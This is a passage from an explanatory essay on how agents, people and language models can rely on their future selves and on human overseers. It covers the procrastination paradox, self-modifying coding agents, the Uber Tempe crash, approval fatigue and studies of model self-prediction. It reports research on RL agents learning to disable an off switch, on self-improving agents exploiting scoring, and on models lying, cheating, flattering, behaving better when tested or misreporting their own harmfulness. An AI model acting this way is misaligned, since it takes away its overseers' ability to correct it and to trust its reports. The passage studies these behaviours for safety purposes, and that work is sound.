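The other three errors don't grow in this way. If an agent has slightly wrong beliefs but acts on them perfectly, it will never choose a successor that looks worse by those beliefs, so its errors stay the same size. The resulting losses can still be large. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.99, the agent loses at most 2 out of 100. But if its beliefs are wrong by 0.01 at each step, the formula that Tětek and colleagues derive allows a loss of 99.5, which they show is at most twice the true worst case. An error in beliefs adds up over a long future even when the agent cannot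 alter itself.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. Still, the result shows that an agent cannot count on its successors almost completely just because it chooses them almost perfectly.

### The button that no version presses

An agent might try to rule out bad successors by requiring a proof before each change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, works this way. But an agent's proofs about its own later reasoning lead to a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky called the *procrastination paradox* in 2013.

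Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, set it out with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. Its default is to press the button now. It will do something else only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

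1. If I wait, my next version will either press the button or wait.
2. It will wait only if it has a proof that a later version will press the button anyway.
3. Whatever my next version proves is true.
4. So a later version will press the button if I wait, and waiting is as good as pressing.

The agent waits. Each later version has the same program and the same reasons, so it waits too, and no version ever presses the button.

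The first two steps describe the program correctly, and the mistake is in the third. Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the agent writes its proofs. Step 3 requires T to contain, for every statement φ, the principle

if T proves φ, then φ.

T cannot contain this principle and remain consistent, even though nobody would use T without believing what it proves. To see why, let φ be 0 = 1. The principle then implies that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if T contains the principle, T is inconsistent and can prove anything.

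A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows how this trust leads to the false conclusion. Whenever T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", it also proves φ. Let φ be the statement that a later version will press the button if this one waits. An agent that trusts any proof of φ in T can therefore prove φ. Each version relies on the next version's proof, and none of the proofs depends on the button actually being pressed.

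If the agent gives up step 3, it has the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the *Löbian obstacle*. It can no longer show that a successor using the same proof system would choose well, so it cannot justify even an obviously safe change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is so demanding because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the second might make, which it cannot do even for its own reasoning. With the button, this weakness is useful because the agent cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it falls back on its default and presses.

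### How this differs from weakness of will

Fallenstein and Soares compare the agent to a person who always plans to do some work "later". The behaviour looks the same but has different causes. O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive planner puts off her report because of present bias. The button agent has no such bias, since every version of it has the same preferences, and pressing the button takes no effort. It also differs from Professor Procrastinate, who fails to do what he had decided to do, because it follows its own reasoning exactly at every step.

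The button agent has no such bias to remove and must instead stop treating its successor's proofs as true. Predicting its successor's behavior more accurately would also help. The next version is the same program in the same situation, so if the present version waits, every later version will too.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In one, each version trusts only a successor with a weaker proof system, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. In the button example, the agent could delay at most seven times before it had to press. The other solution is an endless series of proof systems in which each can trust the next, but only about statements that, if false, would be refuted at some definite time. These include "The system has caused no disaster by time t, for any t" but not "Somebody will press the button eventually," which no amount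 of waiting can refute.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not necessarily remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle still has it in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define an earlier agent as trusting a later one if, given the power to modify the later agent, it would not prefer to do so.

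Demski and colleagues consider agents that use *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, much as a resolute planner does. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and the outcome depends only on its behaviour, it never strictly prefers to alter itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has no later decisions to trust.

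They also prove a result for an agent that decides case by case and knows only the rule by which it will choose later. The proof assumes that the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best act it could name now. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and admit that the assumption is strong. It also comes close to assuming what the agent was supposed to establish, that its later self will choose well.

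### Tests instead of proofs

Programs that rewrite themselves now exist, and their designers have mostly given up on proving that each change is an improvement. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its designers argue that better test results are also evidence that the agent has become better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task. That is plausible, but a version that does well on the current tasks could still produce poor successors.

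The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), addresses this by scoring each version on its descendants' results instead of its own. This is closer in spirit to the realistic value function because it evaluates a change by the agents that follow from it. But the score is an estimate from recorded results, so it offers nothing like the theorem's guarantee.

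Both systems also depend on the tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that when the measure of success stays fixed, the tests can become too easy and agents can exploit flaws in the scoring. The system it describes revises its evaluators along with its agents, but accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator.

Good test results can mislead even when nobody exploits the scoring. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a program that learns to sort points on a line into two classes. It uses a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, and adds a higher power whenever that improves its results on the data it has. But if the powers can rise without limit, the program can eventually fit any labels, and a good fit no longer shows that it will classify new points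 correctly.

Wang and colleagues prove that the standard guarantee of learning from limited data survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the predictors the agent could come to use. They propose accepting a change only if the new version does better by a set margin on data kept separate from training and stays below a cap on flexibility that depends on how much data is available. The cap also applies to every later version, so the agent cannot exceed it through a long series of changes that each look like an improvement.

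## Counting on human intervention

Many systems leave the last check to a person, who can reject a change to the code, press a stop button or take the wheel. Anyone estimating the risk of such a system has to decide how far to count on that person. Actualists and possibilists have less to disagree about here than in the case of Procrastinate, because both treat other people's conduct as a fact to plan around. Both would therefore want evidence that the person will step in and that stepping in will help.

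### Four conditions for a rescue

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's files and could delete an old folder. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody still needs it. Deleting the folder is worth 10 if nobody needs it or if the company gets it back, and −100 if the company loses data it needed. Asking the owner first takes longer and is worth 6. If the agent deletes a folder that somebody needs, four things have to go right for the company to recover it:

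1. Somebody notices that it is missing (0.9).
2. They notice before the system overwrites the backup (0.8).
3. They can restore the folder, or reach someone who can (0.9).
4. The backup is complete (0.7).

Each number is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded, so the chance of a rescue is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.45. The chance of losing needed data is then 0.1 × 0.55, or about 0.055, and deleting is worth 10 − 110 × 0.055, or about 4. The agent should ask. If it had considered only whether somebody would notice, it would have put the chance of loss at 0.01 and the value of deleting at 8.9.

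Deleting is better than asking only if the chance of a rescue is above about 0.64. This is hard to achieve, since four steps that each work nine times in ten have only a 0.66 chance of all working. But if the agent checks the backup and finds it complete, the chance of a rescue rises to 0.65, which makes deleting slightly better than asking.

Averages can also mislead here. Suppose half of the needed folders are in daily use, and people always notice their loss in time. For the rest, people notice 80 per cent of losses, and only 55 per cent of those in time. The average chance of noticing a loss is still 0.9, and the average chance that a noticed loss is noticed in time is still 0.8, but the chance of recovering a rarely used folder is only about 0.28. An agent that tidies up will mostly delete rarely used folders, so it should use the lower figure.

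### When something changes the agent's action

An agent that learns while a person supervises it can come to count on that person without anyone having intended it to. Whether it does depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a small change to the usual model of reinforcement learning. Normally the agent's policy π selects an action and the agent carries it out. Langlois and Everitt add a rule that comes between the two:

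P(a | π, s) = the chance that the agent ends up doing a in situation s if its policy is π.

If nothing interferes, this is the chance that the policy selects a. Otherwise, the rule can represent a supervisor who overrides dangerous moves, a worn motor, or damage the agent has done to itself. Because the rule can depend on the whole policy as well as the action selected now, it also covers a supervisor who examines the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

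Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in which next action, a′, they use to update an estimate. Once something can change the agent's actions, there are three candidates for a′:

- In Q-learning, it is the action with the highest estimate.
- In what Langlois and Everitt call *virtual Sarsa*, it is an action that the agent's policy selects.
- In *empirical Sarsa*, it is the action that the agent ends up doing.

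Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns the values of the best policy for a world without modifications, even though it trains in a world that has them, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. The same holds for virtual Sarsa if its random exploration also fades. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at every later step, but it chooses its present action as if that action won't be modified. It doesn't always converge, because changing the policy can also change the modifications.

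They also consider *evolution strategies*, which try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. These strategies take every modification into account, including any that affects the present action.

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. This is a counterexample to what other researchers had suggested, that off-policy methods ignore modifications and on-policy methods allow for them.

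### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods on two small grids. In the off-switch test, the agent's route to the goal passes a square where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time. The agent can prevent this by making a detour to a button that disables the switch. In the whisky test, there is a bottle of whisky on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time, and most of these moves lead away from the goal.

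Each method led to good behavior in only one of the two tests. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

Some made-up scores show why. Suppose the goal is worth 50 points and each move subtracts 1. In the off-switch test, suppose the direct route takes 7 moves, the detour takes 13, and an agent that the supervisor stops ends up with −100. In the whisky test, suppose the drink is worth 5 points, the direct route takes 3 moves, the detour takes 5, and drunkenness adds 40 moves on average.

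| Estimate | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Drink the whisky | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores modifications | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |
| Counts modifications | −28.5 | 37 | 12 | 45 |

Both estimates treat a supervisor the same way as a bottle of whisky, because each replaces the agent's chosen action with another one. A method that overlooks the effect of the whisky will therefore also overlook the supervisor. If the method does allow for such effects, it also gives the agent a reason to disable the switch.

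Langlois and Everitt's remedy is to have the designer decide how the training data describe each intervention. If the data record the move the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the drunken stumble as part of the environment. It then learns that its moves seldom work after a drink, and avoids the bottle. For the off switch, the data should record what the agent actually did, so that Q-learning keeps ignoring the supervisor. The same kind of choice determined whether a tremor counted in the cliff walk.

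This requires the designer to know in advance which interventions the agent should allow for. It also works only if the intervention depends on nothing about the policy except what it would do in the present situation. That second condition fails if a supervisor examines the whole network.

An agent that ignores its supervisor doesn't rely on being rescued either, because it plans as if all its actions will be carried out. Empirical Sarsa can come to rely on a rescue. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards. With the guard in place, the edge path in the cliff walk returns about −14 on average. If the guard left, the average would drop to about −42, but the agent's estimate would stay near −14 until the agent had fallen often enough to correct it.

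One precaution is to measure regularly how the agent performs without help. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train a robot arm with automated help but set aside periods without it, so that early help doesn't hide how much the robot has learned. These periods get longer as the robot succeeds in them. Across five tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77 per cent, compared with 14 per cent or more for three other methods, and the robot succeeded more often.

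### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An automated system was driving, with an employee, the operator, at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

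| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | has not detected the pedestrian | looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | switches between "vehicle" and "other", and expects her to stay out of the car's path | looking down |
| 2.6 | classifies her as a bicycle, still out of the car's path | looking down |
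| 1.5 | classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | looking down |
| 1.2 | classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | looking down |
| 1 | still holds back braking | looks up |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | hands over control | turns the wheel |

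The system detected an object more than five seconds before the crash but didn't identify the danger. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently, so it had the system delay hard braking. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

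The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over to avoid a collision. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The rules banned phones, but hers was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving.

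The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, but she would have had to do so before the system recognised the emergency. The NTSB estimated that she needed to start braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for her to stop the car, though she might have slowed it.

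Uber relied on the operator to do what she was supposed to do, with little evidence that she would. The car had a camera pointing at her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

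The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. These findings are compatible because Uber should not have assumed that the operator would watch the road, even though she should have. In the same way, Procrastinate can be to blame for a missing review that his editor should have foreseen.

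The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at spotting failures in systems that seldom fail. A designer who measures how often people catch mistakes therefore cannot assume that the rate will hold as the system improves. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake on 1 trip in 100 and its operator catches 80 per cent of them, so that 2 trips in 1,000 end badly. If engineers halve the number of mistakes but the operator comes to trust the system and catches only half of those that remain, 2.5 trips in 1,000 will end badly.

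After the crash, Uber stopped holding back braking and put a second person in each car again. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds.

### Alarms and the last chance to act

Better alarms help only if they come while a rescue is still possible. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long rescue remains possible for simulated robot arms. They saved the state of each run every few steps, restarted the run several times from each saved state, and estimated the chance of success from there. They counted a state as recoverable if that chance was at least one half.

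In one of their main tests, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of these had any recoverable point if the robot just carried on, but 34 had one if it could also use a scripted manoeuvre, which usually meant pausing, letting go of the object and pulling back before trying again. Whether a failure is recoverable therefore depends on what the rescuer can do. A rescue attempt can also make things worse. In a test with a less reliable robot, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

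When the robot simply carried on, each alarm system sounded too late for recovery more than half the time. But alarms set off at random times were also too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures, because the chance to recover tended to end early. In the 14 failures that were recoverable without the manoeuvre, the last point at which the robot could recover typically came at step 44 of 220.

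Sounding alarms more readily would catch more failures in time, but would also interrupt more runs that were going well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when this stops being worthwhile if an alarm makes the robot reset and start again. In the test with 66 failures, about 14 per cent of runs failed. Stopping a failed run at the very beginning would save time worth 0.23 of a reset, while stopping a good run would waste about 1.3 resets, counting the new attempt. If f is the share of good runs that the alarm stops, the two sides balance when

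0.137 × 0.23 = 0.863 × f × 1.3,

which makes f about 0.028. So even an alarm that caught every failure immediately could afford to stop only about 3 per cent of good runs. One real alarm system, which was slower and missed some failures, could afford 1 per cent and in fact stopped 7 per cent.

The only harm here is lost time. Uber faced a similar choice when it held back braking to avoid needless stops, but a missed alarm in a car can kill someone, so accepting many more false alarms is justified there.

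### Approval before the act

If nobody can undo an act, the person has to step in before it happens. *AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a method for robots that discover they were acting on a false belief, assigns an infinite cost to undoing an irreversible act. If the robot would have to undo such an act to correct its mistake, it must refer the problem to someone else. But if the agent tidying files has deleted a folder that has no backup, the person it turns to can't restore it either.

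Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated an agent that chooses a check for each action before carrying it out. It can go ahead, check the action again, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm) or ask a person. It picks the option with the lowest value of

share of mistakes that get through × chance of a mistake × seriousness + cost of the check.

The sandbox is available only for changes the agent can reverse, and human approval only for serious changes it can't. With both options available, 7.0 per cent of runs included a seriously harmful mistake, compared with 15.5 per cent when the agent could only recheck actions using the same amount of computation. A simpler rule gave the strongest available check to the actions with the highest chance of a mistake multiplied by its seriousness. This reduced the rate slightly, to 5.8 per cent, but sent 45 per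 cent more actions to people.

All these results assume that human approval lets through only 4 per cent of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this share, and published figures for coding agents suggest that it can be much higher.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

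The share of dangerous commands that people refuse is a more useful figure than their overall approval rate. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. According to Hyrax, a software vendor, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent.

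If that figure held in the simulation, asking a person would be worse than having the agent check the action again, which Zhang and colleagues assume lets through 42 per cent of mistakes. Their agent would ask only about twice in a run of 20 actions, so people might read its requests more carefully. But the testers stopped only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

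Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That may be right, but users can reject a plan simply because they want something different, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous one.

Anthropic responded by making an automatic check the default on most of its subscription plans. In the test that Hyrax describes, this check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and that rate did not change with the length of the session.

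The agent tidying files faces the same problem when it asks the folder's owner. Asking was worth 6, assuming the owner would consider the question. If the owner has already answered 50 such questions and now stops only 5 per cent of mistakes, asking is worth about 4.3 before counting the delay, compared with 4.0 for deleting the folder without asking.

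## How well people and language models forecast their own conduct

An agent that can't rely on a tired owner to catch its mistakes needs a good estimate of how often it will make them. Procrastinate needs a similar estimate, since his decision depends on p, the chance that he writes the review. The obvious way to get such an estimate is to ask the agent. Economists have compared people's forecasts of their own conduct with what they later did, and researchers now run similar tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots.

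### Paying for visits that never happen

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. At two of the clubs, ten visits cost $100 and unlimited visits cost $70 to $85 a month. At $70, the monthly contract is cheaper only for someone going more than seven times a month. Members who paid the full monthly fee went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss was about $600 over the whole membership.

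Inaccurate forecasts would explain this. The researchers asked 48 health club users at a California shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month. They expected to go 9.5 times on average, while members of the New England clubs actually went an average of 4.17 times a month. At 9.5 visits a month, a $70 contract works out to about $7.40 a visit, so it would be a good choice if the forecast were right.

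The two averages come from different people, however, and nobody checked how often the 48 actually went. Some members may also choose the monthly contract because they dislike paying at the door, and a sophisticated planner might choose it so that each visit is free and she goes more often. When the researchers told the people in the mall to assume they would go five times a month, 18 of the 48 still preferred the monthly contract, so false forecasts are probably not the whole explanation.

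Members' delay in cancelling after they stopped going fits naivety better. The monthly contract renewed automatically until they cancelled it, and on average 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that people with accurate beliefs and no present bias would put off cancelling for ten days at most. They think the simplest explanation is that members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, though they grant that pressure from sales staff could account for most of the findings.

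### Forecasts of paid work

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, compared people's forecasts of their own choices with the choices they later made. Over seven weeks, they asked 100 people how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date, and what they expected to choose when a later date arrived. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, but they predicted little of this drop. The drop corresponds to a β of 0.83 in the economists' model of present bias.

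In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2016) compared people's forecasts about themselves with their forecasts about others. On the first day of an accounting course, 57 students learned that they had to choose a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor by 2 April. On average, students expected to do this 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to do it 9 days before. The real average was 7 days before, and about a quarter of the students missed the deadline. The survey was anonymous, so Fedyk could compare only averages. The gap between the two forecasts also appeared when students answered only one of the questions, so it did not depend on seeing them side by side.

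The published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté* reports the same pattern in an online experiment with real work. Participants had an estimated β of 0.82. They expected a β of 0.87 for other people, which is close, but a β of 1.03 for themselves, which means no present bias.

A later experiment found that people were more aware of their own present bias. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a similar design over three days, but measured present bias separately for effort and money, which the earlier experiments had assumed to be equal. They found a clear bias only for effort. In their main sample of 80 people, participants chose about 4.2 more tasks for a future day than for the present one. They had predicted a difference of about 3.1, roughly three-quarters of the actual figure, and the gap between the two was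 not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Actual β | β expected of oneself | β expected of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 | not measured |
| Fedyk, published version | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| Cerrone and colleagues, effort only | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | not measured |

Cerrone and colleagues suggest that their participants may have done better because they were predicting one day ahead instead of one week. If so, the result gives Procrastinate little reason to trust his own predictions, because he has to predict what he will do next month. On average, participants did not overestimate their own present bias in any of the three experiments.

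### When people learn from experience

Overconfidence does more harm if it also leads people into temptation. In *The Restraint Bias* (2009), Nordgren and colleagues found that recovering smokers who had more confidence in their self-control put themselves in more situations that tempted them to smoke. They were also more likely to have relapsed four months later. The smokers may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that confidence caused the relapses. But it fits the case for sophisticated planning, since someone who expects to resist temptation has no reason to avoid it.

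In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott and colleagues found much better forecasts among people who took out payday loans, which are small, short-term and expensive. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, but the rest were right on average.

The experienced borrowers may have learned from earlier loans. But people who repay their first loan and never return don't become experienced borrowers, so the experienced group may contain more people who can easily and correctly predict that they will borrow again. A forecast that is right on average can also be wrong for many individuals.

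Gym members also have plenty of experience, yet many seem to learn little from it, perhaps partly because they misremember it. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, used data from a field experiment on exercise and found that people overestimated how often they had gone to the gym. Those who overestimated their past visits more also overestimated their future visits more, and they would pay less for an incentive to go. A borrower gets a demand for payment, but nothing reminds a gym member of a missed visit. The link between memory and forecasts is only a correlation, so it does not prove that showing people their attendance records would correct their forecasts. It does suggest that Procrastinate should count his finished reviews instead of trying to recall them.

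### Asking a language model what it would do

Language models readily describe how they would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether these descriptions are accurate. They ran nine sets of tests on nine models, three of which they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The tests covered behavior such as lying under pressure, cheating for a better score, and breaking the rules of a task.

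Each set of tests has many *conditions*. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the model predicts how often it will give up a correct answer in that subject after the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar then calculate the correlation r between the predicted and actual rates. An r of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the model's behaviour, and an r of 0 means they are no guide to it. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts the conditions in which it is more likely to go wrong.

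Models given only a description of the situation scored 0.04. One of them predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. Models did better when given their own measured rates in other conditions, and better still when given the exact test questions. But methods that predicted a model's behaviour without asking it about itself did at least as well.

| What the predictor sees | Model predicts itself | Alternative prediction |
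|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (the model predicts AI agents in general) |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (a separate model reads the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (the model predicts AI agents in general) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35 (other models predict themselves) |
| Other models' measured behaviour | not applicable | 0.53 (their average) |

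Low scores could be partly due to chance, because a measured rate depends partly on luck and even a perfect predictor would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest score possible given this noise, leaving out cases in which a model's behaviour hardly varied. Models that saw the exact questions typically reached 27 per cent of that maximum.

It could also be that models all behave alike, so that no model has anything special to know about itself. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

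share = 1 − (r_pool/c)².

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise allows. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. It was only about 0.04 on a test of factual knowledge, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. On some tests of whether agents follow a policy, it was as high as 0.97, which left much that could be predicted only from information about the model itself.

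When models were given the same information but asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, their predictions got no worse. If models had private knowledge of their own tendencies, the predictions should have got worse. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour even better, though that comparison is a little unfair because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. The answers matched the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25, which is almost no difference.

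A model's record helps predict its conduct, but the model has no advantage in using it. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model, predicted better from the same record, scoring 0.66 against 0.21 on the test of lying under pressure. The models also predicted no better from their own records than from those of other models.

After allowing for how other models behave, Blandfort and Pawar still found a small correlation (0.12) between models' behaviour and the predictions those models made from the exact questions. This may reflect slight self-knowledge, but a model could also predict this well by reading the questions carefully.

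### A flattering answer

Like Fedyk's students, models predicted that they would do better than others. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On the test of factual knowledge, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

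More capable models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four tests where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the three strongest models scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller ones when predicting themselves from a description. The margin of error runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models predict from the exact questions, but it helped about as much with other models' behaviour as with their own.

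Training a model on its own record can also change how it behaves, which makes its account of itself out of date. Suppose a model abandons correct answers 30 per cent of the time, and its developers train it to report that rate. After the training, it may abandon them only 20 per cent of the time but still report 30. Blandfort and Pawar found changes of this kind in the four models they trained. They also found that what the models learned about themselves in one test did not carry over broadly to other tests.

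These tests have limits. In the longer tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, so they had to guess how the whole interaction would unfold. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. The tests would then be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere, but its own predictions would be no more trustworthy.

### Models that know they have become worse

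An earlier study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), seems to point the other way. The team trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure computer code. This kind of training can make a model harmful in ways unrelated to trivia or code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The team then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage.

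At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, collected ten replies to each prompt and scored the most harmful one. They also asked the models to rate themselves, for instance by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or by giving a number. Both the harmfulness scores and the self-ratings run from 0 to 1. Across 15 versions of the models, they had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the more harmful versions generally rated themselves as more harmful.

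The two studies test different kinds of self-knowledge. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model whose general character had changed a great deal, while Blandfort and Pawar took one version at a time and asked in which situations it would behave worst. A person may know that she has become less reliable since changing jobs but not know which deadlines she will miss. A planner deciding on a particular act usually needs the second kind of knowledge, about how it will behave in a specific situation.

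Vaugrante and colleagues also did not include the controls that Blandfort and Pawar used, such as testing whether an unaltered model could predict the changes from a description of the training. They acknowledge that models may have learned to describe themselves as harmful without examining themselves. An even simpler explanation is possible for the trivia models, which were trained to give wrong answers. They might say they are harmful because, for an ordinary model, that is the wrong answer.

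The results after corrective training fit this suspicion. The trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The self-ratings had recovered much further than the behaviour, although the scales are not strictly comparable because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies. A model trained to give correct answers again might say "harmless" because that is what a model is supposed to say. This explanation works less well for the models trained on insecure code, which also rated themselves as more harmful, though the effect was weaker.

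So a sudden rise in a model's self-rated harmfulness is a good reason to test it, but a low rating doesn't justify skipping the test, because the models rated themselves nearly harmless while still giving many harmful replies. Vaugrante and colleagues add that a model capable of deception might misreport its state on purpose.

### Predicting a danger and avoiding it

A correct forecast is useful only if the planner acts on it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined systems in which a language model predicts the consequences of an agent's next action before the agent takes it. In their main tests, the same model served as both agent and predictor. They compared an agent that had no predictions, one that could request a prediction and was free to ignore it, and one whose actions were checked by a gate that sent back any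 that looked dangerous to be revised.

The predictions made little difference when agents were free to ignore them. In tests on office-style computer tasks, four agents' safety scores changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The agents asked for a prediction in only 25 to 47 per cent of these tasks. When they did ask, they usually changed their planned action, but seldom to a safer one.

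The gate worked better on the computer tasks, where it raised all four safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points. But it used about six times as much computation, and two of the agents completed noticeably less of their work. In simulated household tasks, one agent's share of tasks completed safely rose from about 20 to 33 per cent, while another's fell from about 28 to 21 per cent.

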